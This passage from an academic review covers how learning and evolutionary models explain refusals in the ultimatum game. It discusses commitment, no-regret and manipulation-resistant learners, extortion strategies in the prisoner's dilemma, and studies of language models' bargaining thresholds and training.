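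Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from eleven studies in which responders reacted to actual offers. They fitted a curve of the same form but allowed the acceptance rate at an offer of zero to differ from one half. The estimated rate was clearly below one half, and over a range of low offers people refused more often than they accepted. A selfish responder who makes mistakes would not refuse this often, because mistakes could at most lower her acceptance rate to close to one half.

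The other way is to let the responder choose a threshold in advance, as in most of the learning models. A lower threshold weakly dominates a higher one, so the higher one should be rarer, although mistakes can keep it in use. The frequency of thresholds should therefore fall across the whole range from 0 to 1.

The frequencies did not fall in this way in data from eight studies that asked people for their thresholds or for a reply to each possible offer. Fewer people had a threshold below a quarter of the pie than between a quarter and a half, and zero was far from the most common choice. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that no model in which refusing can only do harm explains why people refuse. Such models include those of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues, as well as Akdeniz and van Veelen's own versions with local changes.

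The comparison is simple, but the mismatch is too large to be explained by a few odd choices. It is strong evidence that people who refuse want something besides the money on offer, but weaker evidence against the 1995 model, because Gale and colleagues did not claim that people in laboratories had reached the model's resting points. The prediction also assumes that the noise itself does not favour particular thresholds. If confused responders often insisted on half, thresholds of one half could be more common than slightly lower ones.

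We can conclude even less about artificial learners from the human data. The models assume that a responder has no separate taste for refusing. This assumption fails for people, but it holds for a program rewarded only with its share of the pie. We can check the models by training such a program and recording its thresholds. If higher thresholds were not rarer, we would have to look for a flaw in the model or for some way in which refusing had earned the program more.

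The human data also do not show that observable thresholds are needed to explain how people play. *Evolution and the ultimatum game: An agent-based model with interbirth intervals and population structure* (Schank and Miller, 2026) reports average human offers of 0.415 and average thresholds of 0.271, and its model produces similar patterns even though no agent can see another's threshold. The agents live in small groups and must play a minimum number of games between births. An agent that gets rich quickly by making stingy offers cannot reproduce any sooner, which reduces the reward for stinginess. Groups with many refusals have fewer offspring, which favours offers that leave a safety margin above responders' thresholds.

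Schank and Miller report that their simulations broadly matched several features of the human data, including the distribution of thresholds, although simulated responders generally refused less often than people do. The results changed when resources were persistently scarce or plentiful. Their account depends on births and group survival, so it offers little guidance about programs that learn from their own payoffs.

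### Emotions as commitments

If people do have a taste for refusing poor offers, we still need to explain where it came from. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) takes up an answer that the economist Robert Frank developed in the late 1980s, partly inspired by Schelling. In Frank's view, moral sentiments let people commit themselves credibly to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational.

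An angry responder can make her refusal believable without the third-party bet that Schelling's house buyer needs. Suppose accepting an offer of 1 out of 4 feels as bad to her as losing 1.5 units. She prefers to refuse such an offer, so she will carry out her threat to do so. A proposer who knows this does better to offer 2. Acting on her anger costs her money, but a temper that others know about can earn her more than she loses.

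Some experimental results fit this account. Responders refuse fewer unequal offers when a computer generates them, and whether they refuse also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. A threat to refuse is useful only against someone whose choice it can influence, so it makes sense for anger to depend on whether the proposer is responsible for the offer. Responders who simply disliked unequal payoffs would treat these cases alike. The results do not establish Frank's explanation, however, because a taste for punishing bad intentions would produce the same behaviour whatever its origin.

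The weak point is that uncommitted people can imitate committed ones. A responder who looks ready to refuse but would accept anything gets the same good offers and loses nothing when a proposer tests her with a low offer. If many people could do this, proposers would stop taking angry looks seriously. In their article on morality, Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge the problem but set it aside, arguing from human behaviour that evolution has solved it somehow. That is a reasonable way to study people, but it doesn't show whether another kind of learner could solve the problem.

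If proposers can choose their partners, a visible high threshold may also leave a responder without any offers, because proposers prefer responders who refuse less. In Nowak and colleagues' simulations, and in the version with three traits, players are paired at random and a proposer cannot avoid a demanding responder.

### Reputation or commitment

Nowak and colleagues describe their result as an effect of reputation, and Schank and Miller classify it that way too. Akdeniz and van Veelen consider this label defensible but prefer to call the mechanism commitment. They argue that the act of refusing still lowers a responder's payoff, and that the benefit comes from being the sort of responder who refuses. Reputation is one way for proposers to recognise such responders. Proposers may also pick up other cues, and experiments suggest that people can predict refusals with some success even without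 knowing a responder's reputation.

The choice of label matters when a responder knows that nobody will hear what she does. If she refuses low offers only to protect her reputation, she should now accept any positive offer, but if she has a fixed disposition to refuse them, she will still refuse. The simulations cannot distinguish these cases because each agent has one threshold for all occasions. A learner that could tell public meetings from private ones might learn to refuse low offers in public and accept them in private. Proposers who knew that a meeting was private would then have no reason to offer that learner more than the minimum.

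Frank's account therefore explains why people refuse offers in anonymous experiments where they meet each partner once, which reputation alone does not. A defender of reputation can reply that people bring habits from public life into the laboratory, much as Gale and colleagues suggest. For a program, the question is whether it has learned one threshold for every situation or a separate one for each situation it can recognise.

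### Showing and hiding a threshold

Proposers always want to know a responder's threshold, so that they know how much they can keep. A responder with a high threshold also wants the proposer to know it, since he may otherwise make an offer that she will refuse. But a responder with a low threshold would rather hide it and receive the offer he makes to responders he knows nothing about. Akdeniz and van Veelen think some information could spread even without reputations, because proposers and high-threshold responders both want high thresholds to be known.

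Akdeniz and van Veelen leave these incentives out of their simulations, where every threshold, high or low, has the same chance *s* of being seen. They say that in reality this chance would probably evolve too.

That could undo part of the benefit to strangers. Suppose half of responders have a threshold of 0.2 and the other half a threshold of 0.5. A proposer who cannot tell them apart earns 0.5 by offering everyone 0.5. If he offers 0.2, he keeps 0.8 but only half of responders accept, so he earns 0.4 on average. He therefore offers 0.5, and the undemanding responders get more than they would have accepted because the demanding ones are among them. But if all the demanding responders can prove their thresholds, he can infer that anyone who gives no proof has a threshold of 0.2, and he offers her 0.2.

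An undemanding responder would then gain by faking the proof, which is the imitation problem again. If fakes were common, proposers would learn to ignore the signal, and *s* would in effect fall. How far learners move towards the responder's preferred split therefore depends on whether responders can show their thresholds in a way that others cannot easily copy.

### Commitment by proposers

In the three-trait model, proposers also have a limit, the highest threshold they will match. A proposer who refuses to match a threshold of 0.9 gives up 0.1, just as a responder does when she refuses an offer of 0.1. If responders could see this limit before settling on a demand, they would have reason to lower their demands to it. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that if responders always saw the limit and could adjust to it, the advantage would return to proposers. They do not consider it useful to keep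 adding layers of observation.

They suggest instead that offers and thresholds have not risen above one half because the nature of the ultimatum game lets proposers commit more easily than responders. (Their closing sentence names proposers as the side that ends up worse off, but the argument makes sense only if they mean responders.) They do not model this suggestion or explain why proposers can commit more easily. The rules make an offer final, but that helps the proposer only if he makes it before he has to respond to a threshold. Even if proposers have an advantage, that does not explain why the division should stop at one half rather than at a third or a quarter. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, responders who could commit first mostly asked for about half, which fits the suggestion but fits a concern for fairness equally well.

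## A learner against a player that does not adapt

A responder can benefit from commitment even if nobody sees her threshold in advance. If she never changes it, proposers who learn will discover it from their own payoffs. A proposer who never raises his offer has the same advantage over responders who learn. Neither needs the foresight of an idealized committer, because a program that always made the same move would do as well.

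### Four pairings

To see how this works in the two-offer game, we can hold one population constant in the replicator equations. Suppose every proposer always offers low. Then *x* is 0, and the responders' equation becomes

*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*).

The odds of acceptance, *y*/(1 − *y*), now grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) per unit of time. Going from 1% acceptance to 99% multiplies the odds by 9,801, so it takes about 9.2 units.

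If responders always refuse low offers instead, *y* is 0 and the proposers' equation becomes *x*′ = 2*x*(1 − *x*). High offers then rise from 1% to 99% in about 4.6 time units. Proposers learn twice as fast as responders because they lose 2 units by making a low offer, while a responder loses only 1 by refusing one.

The table shows the final payoffs, with the proposer's first.

| | Responders learn | Responders always refuse low offers |
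|---|---|---|
| **Proposers learn** | 2, 2 or 3, 1, depending on the start | 2, 2 |
| **Proposers always offer low** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the earlier example, two learning populations started with 90% high offers and 40% acceptance of low offers, and settled on the even split. Proposers who always offer low eventually do better from the same starting acceptance rate. Acceptance passes two thirds after about 1.1 time units, after which low offers earn more than high ones would. These proposers have made up their early losses after about 2.3 time units, and they go on to earn 3 instead of 2.

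If a fixed proposer always offers less than a fixed responder will accept, both get nothing, however long they play. A responder who learned to accept the constant low offers would earn 1. Each side therefore gains by staying fixed against a learner and by learning against a fixed player.

Fixed players can affect what others learn even when they make up only part of a population. If more than a third of responders always refuse low offers, proposers learn to offer high even if all the other responders would accept anything. Without noise, responders eventually learn to accept low offers if any share of proposers always makes them, but if only 1% of offers are low, acceptance takes about 110 time units to rise from 40% to two thirds.

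Roth and Erev's reinforcement learners, which rarely reached the minimal offer when both sides learned, also behave very differently towards a fixed partner. Suppose a responder with equal starting weights is always offered 1 out of 10. She earns something only when her threshold is 1. If we ignore chance, after about 26 rounds she is accepting half of these offers.

### What a planner can take from a no-regret learner

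The advantage of being fixed extends beyond these learning rules. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version of this result for learners that meet a standard called no regret.

A learner's regret is what it would have earned by using the best single action in every round, minus what it actually earned. Suppose a proposer plays 1,000 rounds against a responder who always refuses low offers. Offering high every time would earn him 2,000. If he makes 50 low offers while learning, he earns 1,900, so his regret is 100, or 0.1 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round falls towards zero as play continues, whatever the other player does.

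The Stackelberg payoff is the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, when the other player then chooses a best reply. If several replies are equally good, the other player is assumed to choose the one the committed player prefers. In the two-offer game, the Stackelberg payoff is 3 for the proposer and 2 for the responder.

Deng and colleagues show that a player who knows the game can earn, on average, as close to the Stackelberg payoff as he likes against any no-regret learner, if they play long enough. He does not need to know which learning rule the other player uses. He can do this by repeating one strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply he wants is the learner's only best reply.

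The theorem assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated strategy. A responder does have one, refusing a low offer, but the conclusion still holds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that the committed player can bring about any undominated reply he prefers, and accepting is undominated. Against constant low offers, each refusal adds 1 to the responder's regret, so a no-regret learner can refuse only a vanishing share of them.

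How long this takes depends on how much the fixed player demands. Hartline analyses a common no-regret rule, exponential weights, which multiplies an action's weight by a larger factor the more that action earned or would have earned. Its regret per round over *n* rounds is at most

2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*),

where *k* is the number of actions and *h* the highest possible payoff. For a proposer with forty offers and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 1.5 units per round. Giving in to a threshold of 39 gains him only 1 unit per round, so the guarantee does not even imply that he has learned to do it.

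With the learning rate that Hartline recommends for 10,000 rounds, the proposer offers 39 about 77% of the time by the end. Against a threshold of 20, only 3% of his offers are too low after 500 rounds. A responder who demands almost everything therefore has to go through many more rounds without a deal before the proposer learns to meet the demand.

The guarantee also weakens when one planner faces several learners in the same game. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the planner earns less than the Stackelberg payoff. That payoff is defined for learners who respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which no-regret learning does not ensure.

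### Learning rules that resist manipulation

In some games, a planner can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff by changing his behaviour over time. Deng and colleagues construct an example with a mean-based learner, which almost always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. Exponential weights is mean-based. In the table, the planner chooses the row and his payoff comes first. A reward of 0.1 replaces the very small number in the original.

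| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if he always played Bottom, the learner would switch to Middle. No fixed strategy earns the planner more than 0.

Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50, Middle −500 and Right 0. Once the planner switches, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total doesn't return to 0 until the last round. The planner earns 2 in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

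The learner has no regret at the end, since no single action would have earned it more than 0. But if it had played Middle in exactly the rounds in which it played Right, it would have earned about 450 more. Swap regret measures these missed gains separately for the rounds in which the learner used each action. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a planner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg payoff against a learner whose swap regret per round falls to zero. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection.

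Bargaining usually involves several moves in sequence, and in such games it is less clear how to define swap regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, propose a version called profile swap regret. They take the average record of how the two players' moves were paired and divide it into parts in which each side plays one strategy. They then add up what the learner could have gained by playing a best reply in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest total that any such division gives.

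A learner resists manipulation in these games if and only if its profile swap regret per round approaches zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give a practical algorithm that achieves this. Against this algorithm, a planner's total gain above the Stackelberg payoff over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*, so the gain per round approaches zero.

These rules don't help a learner much in the ultimatum game. They stop a planner from taking more than the Stackelberg payoff, but a proposer's Stackelberg payoff is already 39 of the 40 units, so a responder with the best of these guarantees would still learn to accept 1. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) also points to games in which both players gain if the learner can be manipulated, so resisting manipulation is not always in a learner's interest.

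### Shaping what another agent learns

In machine learning, opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how another agent learns. An ordinary learner favours the action that earns the highest payoff against the other player's present behaviour. A shaper also counts the payoffs it will receive after the other player's behaviour changes.

Deng and colleagues describe the problem a shaper faces against a mean-based learner. The learner's next move depends only on how much each of its actions would have earned so far, so the shaper can treat these totals as a state and choose its own moves to steer them. How to find the best sequence of moves in general is an open question.

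In the two-offer game, the responder's total for accepting exceeds her total for refusing by the number of low offers she has received. High offers don't change this difference, so no later offer can make her less willing to accept. A proposer who expects to play for long enough should therefore offer low from the start.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures a planner by its Stackelberg regret, the gap between the Stackelberg payoff and what the planner earned. This can differ from ordinary regret. Suppose proposers have settled on the high offer, an even split, while 43% of responders would accept a low one. Low offers would earn about 1.3 on average, so a proposer who earns 2 from high offers has no ordinary regret. The same proposer has a Stackelberg regret of 1 per round, because persistent low offers could have taught responders to accept and earned 3.

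These calculations assume that the responder learns mainly from this one proposer, or that all proposers act alike. In a large population, a proposer who acts alone bears the whole loss from his refused offers, while every other proposer benefits from what responders learn.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A fixed player can also exploit a learner in a game that seems to give neither side an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that when the same two players repeat this game indefinitely, one of them can force a fixed relation between their average scores.

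Such strategies need to remember only the previous round. In one example, the player cooperates with a probability that depends on that round's outcome. Whatever her opponent does, her gain above the mutual-defection score of 1 is three times his.

| Previous round | Probability that she cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| She cooperated, he defected | 1/2 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 7/26 |
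| Both defected | 0 |

If he always defects, they soon both defect forever and earn 1 each per round. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. He then earns 21/11 per round, about 1.91, and she earns 41/11, about 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, he gains 0.91 and she gains 2.73. Always cooperating is the best he can do, although he would have earned 3 per round if she had always cooperated too.

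Press and Dyson call these strategies extortionate, and the ratio between the two gains is the extortion factor. She can choose any factor, but as it grows, his best score falls towards 1 and he has less reason to cooperate. In one set of simulations, she used a factor of 5 while he changed his strategy in small steps that raised his score. In every run, she ended up earning 3.94, the highest score possible under her strategy, and he earned 1.59. Press and Dyson found the same result in many more runs but did not prove that it always holds.

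The learner behaves differently if he realises that the extortionate player might change her strategy in response to him. He can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their payoffs, hoping she will accept a smaller extortion factor. This is why Press and Dyson say that he faces an ultimatum game. Her extortion factor is the proposal, and he can accept it by cooperating or refuse it by defecting. With a factor of 3, her gain above the mutual defection payoff is three times his, the same split as a low offer in the two-offer game.

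Understanding the situation helps him only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and gone to lunch, as Press and Dyson imagine, his resistance achieves nothing. His only way to find out whether she is still watching may be to refuse for a while and see whether she gives way.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Extortion works less well when successful strategies spread through a single population, because extortioners then meet each other more often and hold each other to the mutual-defection score. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, up to about ten players with their settings. In populations that small, a player can succeed by keeping a rival's score low, even if both do badly. In larger populations, extortioners helped to break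 up groups of constant defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports simulations of 100 players in which populations that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. Generous strategies use the mathematics of extortion in reverse. They reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly, and the generous player takes the larger share of any loss when cooperation breaks down. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) also concludes that extortion is unstable, unless extortioners can recognise each other and treat their own kind differently.

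Whether extortion survives depends on how strategies spread and who meets whom. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models players on a network. Extortion died out when players copied their neighbours, but it could survive when each player adjusted to its own situation.

Hilbe and colleagues also let two separate populations play against each other, so that extortioners never met each other. When both populations evolved at a similar pace, neither could extort the other. When one adapted much faster, the slower one learned to extort it and, in one example, took more than 90% of the gains. Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. The extortioners have to change slowly because they would otherwise switch to outright defection once their partners had learned to cooperate,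 and the cooperation would collapse.

A fixed player is the extreme case of a slow learner, and learning slowly also helps in the two-offer game, where proposers and responders are again separate populations. With evenly divided responders, no noise and equal learning speeds, the even split needs about 84% of proposers to offer high at the start. That share falls to about 18% if proposers learn ten times as fast as responders, and rises to more than 98% if responders learn ten times as fast as proposers.

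### Selection of stubborn types among learners

Stubbornness can also spread through a single population if players can all insist on the same terms without conflict. Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, finds this in a model of players who dislike inequality. They play a variant of the Nash demand game. Each player demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units of a pie of 10 at the same time as the other, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10.

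Selfish players care only about their own share. Inequity-averse players value an outcome at their own share minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares. Each player plays 50 rounds with one partner over its lifetime. It learns by fictitious play, counting the partner's past demands and choosing the best reply to their frequencies. Starting beliefs are random. Preferences guide a player's choices, but its number of offspring depends only on the units it collects.

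Over the 50 rounds, averse players collect more units on average than selfish players do, 236 to 228 against a selfish partner and 234 to 223 against an averse one. The averse type therefore takes over under any process in which types that collect more units grow faster. In simulated populations of 200, it took over in 990 of 1,000 runs.

One reason is that averse players give in less readily. Suppose a player expects the partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player lowers its own demand to 2.5 once a demand of 7.5 seems more than 50% likely, but an averse player does so only above about 71%. So when a mixed pair ends up with an unequal split, the selfish player has usually learned to take less. Unequal splits favoured the averse player in 7.2% of mixed pairs and the selfish player in 2.1%.

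The other reason is that two averse players agree sooner, after about 2.8 rounds on average compared with 6.1 for two selfish ones, so they waste less of the pie. Both advantages come from learning during a lifetime. Torsell contrasts this with earlier models that go straight to an equilibrium. In some of those models, fair-minded players succeed only if partners can recognise them.

A player who always demanded 7.5 would also teach a learning partner to give in, but two such extortioners would get nothing from each other, and in a single population they could meet. Two players of the averse type avoid this problem because both can insist on half.

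Torsell warns that the result covers only two types and one game, and that aversion to inequality might be a disadvantage elsewhere. The result does not transfer directly to the ultimatum game, where the responder sees the offer before she decides. A responder with the same degree of aversion would accept 1 unit out of 4, because her dislike of the 2-unit gap reduces the offer's value to her by only half a unit. With 40 units to divide, she would refuse anything below 7.

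## Language models as proposers and responders

A language model can refuse a low offer without having bargained before. Its developers first train it to predict text, including accounts of people who turn down unfair offers, and then to follow instructions and behave well. Sometimes they add reinforcement learning on tasks with measurable rewards, which may include bargaining. Any of these stages could lead it to refuse low offers. Most of the earlier learning models represent only the last stage, because their agents have no built-in preference for refusing and change only in response to payoffs.

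### Thresholds in recent models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked eight models from four companies for their thresholds, the minimum offer each would accept. They told each model that it had 0 points and its partner had 100, that the partner would offer it some of those points, and that a refusal would leave both with nothing. Each model answered 100 times, with a number from 0 to 100. The table gives average thresholds for models from three of the companies, with standard deviations in brackets. The models on the right reason at length before they answer.

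| Company | Model without explicit reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 10.0 (11.8) | o1: 6.8 (14.2) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 9.2 (3.6) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 7.6 (8.8) |
| DeepSeek | V3: 10.0 (11.5) | R1: 21.9 (3.4) |

In their review of learning in games, Zheng and colleagues report that about half of human responders refuse offers below 20%. All of these models except R1 were less demanding than the human responders.

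R1's thresholds were all fairly close to 22, but the standard deviation of o1's thresholds is twice their average. That would happen if nine in ten were about 1 and the tenth was about 50. A proposer facing o1 would then usually succeed with a tiny offer, although the average threshold is almost 7.

Li and Shirado did not test proposers in this game, but they had the models divide 100 points with a partner who could not refuse. GPT-4o gave away half in 99% of trials, so an even offer from it in the ultimatum game would be no evidence that it expected a refusal. People, by contrast, typically offer 40 to 50% when the other player can refuse and give 20 to 30% when she cannot, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

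### Whether reasoning lowers the threshold

Li and Shirado's results are mixed on whether models that reason at length have lower thresholds. One might expect them to, because an agent that works out its best reply to a single offer should accept any positive amount. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had slightly lower thresholds, but both differences could be due to chance (P = 0.083 for OpenAI, and about 0.09 for Google, estimated from the averages and standard deviations). R1's threshold was more than twice V3's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, also had a higher threshold with its extended thinking switched on.

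R1 behaved like a hard bargainer, demanding more than V3 as the responder and keeping more as the divider when its partner could not refuse. As the divider, it gave away 27.6 points on average, compared with V3's 48.8, so its higher threshold as the responder does not seem to come from a general preference for equal shares.

With this prompt, a high threshold is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. The prompt describes future interaction as uncertain and does not specify whether the partner sees the threshold before making an offer. If the partner does, or if the two will meet again, a threshold above the minimum can bring a better offer. A cleaner test would tell the model that the players meet only once and that the partner cannot see its answer.

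Two models also differ in their training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado avoided this problem by testing a single model in a public goods game, in which four players decide whether to pay into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. So reasoning alone can make a model less cooperative. They did not run this test in the ultimatum game, where it would show whether reasoning lowers the threshold.

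Other researchers word the question differently, which makes their results hard to combine with these. The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a threshold as a bare whole number and does not mention future interaction. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) first gives an example in which the responder accepts $40 out of $100, which could pull answers towards 40. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) instead presents an actual offer and asks the model to accept or reject it. A model that names a threshold of 20 in advance might still accept an actual offer of 10.

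### Refusals copied from people

Some of the best evidence that models copy human refusals is that they refuse more often in the same circumstances as people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) prompted models to take on an emotion, then presented them with a range of unfair splits. Like people, most models refused more often when sad or disgusted than when neutral. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this from their training data, since the ultimatum game is so widely studied. Sadness does not change the payoffs, so a responder that considered only its share would have no reason to refuse more.

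Models can also refuse generous offers when playing a character who would. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), a model playing a member of the Hadza, a people in Tanzania, refused $6 out of $10. The reason given in its response was that taking more than the proposer would go against its egalitarian values. The same offer was acceptable to a model playing a member of the Tsimané, a people in Bolivia, because it was more than half. No model of selfish learning would predict the Hadza character's refusal. The refusal may also misrepresent the Hadza, since the model was working from descriptions of their culture.

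*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had already shown that a model could reproduce the human pattern. It presented models with offers of $0 to $10 out of $10, using 10,000 different pairs of names for the proposer and responder. The largest model almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much like human responders. Smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate. Name pairs that made the model more likely to accept one low offer also made it more likely to accept others.

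The language of the prompt can also affect the result. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. In one version of the prompt, the responder's earnings differed significantly between languages (P = 0.004), but the proposer's did not (P = 0.09). The payoffs were the same in every language, so the difference must come from how the models handle each language or what they associate with it.

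Copying text can also teach a model to accept low offers, because textbooks explain that a rational responder should. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning. When the researchers added a third turn, which gave the second player the final offer, GPT-4 did not fully adapt its strategy. An agent that reasoned backwards from the last turn would have adapted easily, so some of GPT-4's rational play in the standard game was probably recall.

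### Refusals that follow instructions

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies which find that language models refuse low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as rational maximizers, although results vary by model and prompt. A model whose behaviour changes this easily has no fixed threshold for refusing offers. Its user can set the threshold, and telling the model to refuse anything below 40 may be a simple way to commit.

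Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, compared instructions with payoffs more directly. They asked GPT-4 to play a human called Jerry and recorded ten replies to each possible offer out of $10. They then repeated this, describing Jerry as someone who cares a lot about fairness. They trained a separate small neural network to imitate each set of replies, and a simple learning proposer, rewarded only with money, played against each network. For comparison, a third responder of the same kind learned from its own earnings.

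| How the responder learned | What it refused | Split the proposer learned to offer |
|---|---|---|
| From its own earnings | Nothing | Very unequal |
| By imitating GPT-4 as an ordinary person | Offers below about $2 | $8 to the proposer, $2 to the responder |
| By imitating GPT-4 as a fair-minded person | Clearly unequal offers | About $5 each |

The responder that learned from its earnings considered each offer as it came, like Pak's learners, and ended up accepting everything. The other two refused offers because GPT-4 had refused them, and the proposer learned to make offers they would accept. One phrase about fairness in the prompt raised the responder's earnings by about $3. Because the responders were small networks and not language models, the experiment shows how GPT-4's refusals can change what a learning proposer offers, but not whether GPT-4 would keep refusing if it learned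 from its own payoffs.

### Telling the sources apart

We cannot identify the source of a model's refusal of an offer from the refusal alone. For each possible source, the table gives the predictions that would follow if it were the only one.

| Test | Copied from human text | Trained as good behaviour | Learned from bargaining payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer picks the offer at random | Fewer refusals, as among people | Fewer refusals if the model learned to object to unfair conduct | No change, unless refusing such offers had paid differently |
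| Refusing earns the responder 5 points instead of 0 | Threshold stays near a familiar share | Threshold stays near what the model treats as fair | Threshold moves to about 5, if the learning carries over |
| The same model takes the test after each stage of training | Refusals appear before instruction training | Refusals appear with instruction training | Refusals appear only after training on bargaining |

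The first test needs a human benchmark, which may depend on whether the computer is playing for a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a game in which a language model makes the offer on behalf of a person, who receives the money. It asks people how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each offer. If the offer is refused, this person loses money, which doesn't happen when a computer makes an offer on nobody's behalf.

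Rewording the game also helps, because a model may recognise the standard version and repeat a familiar answer. In a study described below, Mila researchers tested language models on the prisoner's dilemma without naming the game, and called the two actions A and B. Researchers could similarly present the ultimatum game as a dispute over server time, with unusual numbers and no mention of offers or fairness.

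Testing one model at several stages of training would be the most direct method. *Coopshift* (2026) does this for seven families of open models, comparing each model before instruction training, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. In five of its six main games, both players have the same options and payoffs. The sixth is a trust game. None of the six lets a responder refuse a division, but the same 21 models could easily play the ultimatum game.

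*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model was trained on economics problems that had correct answers, and was not rewarded for its bargaining. After training, it played Nash equilibria more often in games it had not seen. This does not imply that it would accept low offers in the ultimatum game, because an even split is also a Nash equilibrium there.

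Reinforcement learning on the results of negotiations seems to make models more willing to agree. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trained models to trade as buyers and sellers who do not know each other's valuations. Imitating examples made the models selective about deals, and reinforcement learning then biased them towards closing deals. One would expect this if refusing a deal earns nothing immediately and the learner gives little weight to later benefits.

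### Models trained against each other

None of the studies discussed here trained language models as both proposer and responder in the standard ultimatum game, with each model's share of the money as its reward. The closest evidence comes from small learners, such as those of Coletta and colleagues, and from language models trained on other division games.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models against copies of themselves in two division games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, the players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players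 get coins in proportion to their claims.

The players would earn the most over many rounds, averaging 50 each per round, by telling the truth and always giving all the coins to whoever valued them more. But when the researchers rewarded each player only for its own earnings, models from several families learned to claim everything. Each then got five coins and averaged 27.5 per round. In the version without messages, they also learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including items they valued less.

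The models therefore came to make greedy claims, but the rules made such claims much safer than in the ultimatum game. Two players who both claim all the coins still get half each, while a proposer in the ultimatum game who offers too little gets nothing. No player could refuse a division, so the experiment provides evidence about greedy claims but not about acceptance thresholds.

When Piche and colleagues instead rewarded both players in training for their combined earnings, the average rose to 49.9. But these cooperative models were easy to exploit, and earned only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6.

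They had more success with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than usual. The method adds a term to each update, the product of the opponent's present advantage and the sum of the player's own recent advantages. This term pushes a player towards helping its opponent if the player has been doing well, and towards hurting the opponent if the player has been doing badly. After this training, models mostly cooperated with each other and responded to greedy claims with greedy claims. They averaged 41.6 against copies of themselves and 26.2 against greedy players, which earned 30.0.

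This kind of retaliation works like a responder's refusal in a repeated game. But two of eight training runs still ended in greed. All three runs on a model from another family, Olmo, broke down and produced malformed output.

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a game closer to ordinary bargaining, in which two players divided two dollars by talking for up to ten turns. The players also had secret instructions, which could include a minimum amount to accept. The player who ended with more money got a reward of 1, whatever the amount, and the other got −1. Both got 0 if they split the money equally or did not agree in time.

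Under this reward, a responder who accepts 90 cents loses the game and gets −1, but one who holds out until time runs out gets 0. Setting aside the secret instructions, a responder should therefore refuse every offer below one dollar. Since refusing is the best reply, a model that learned to do so would not be showing a concern for fairness or making a commitment.

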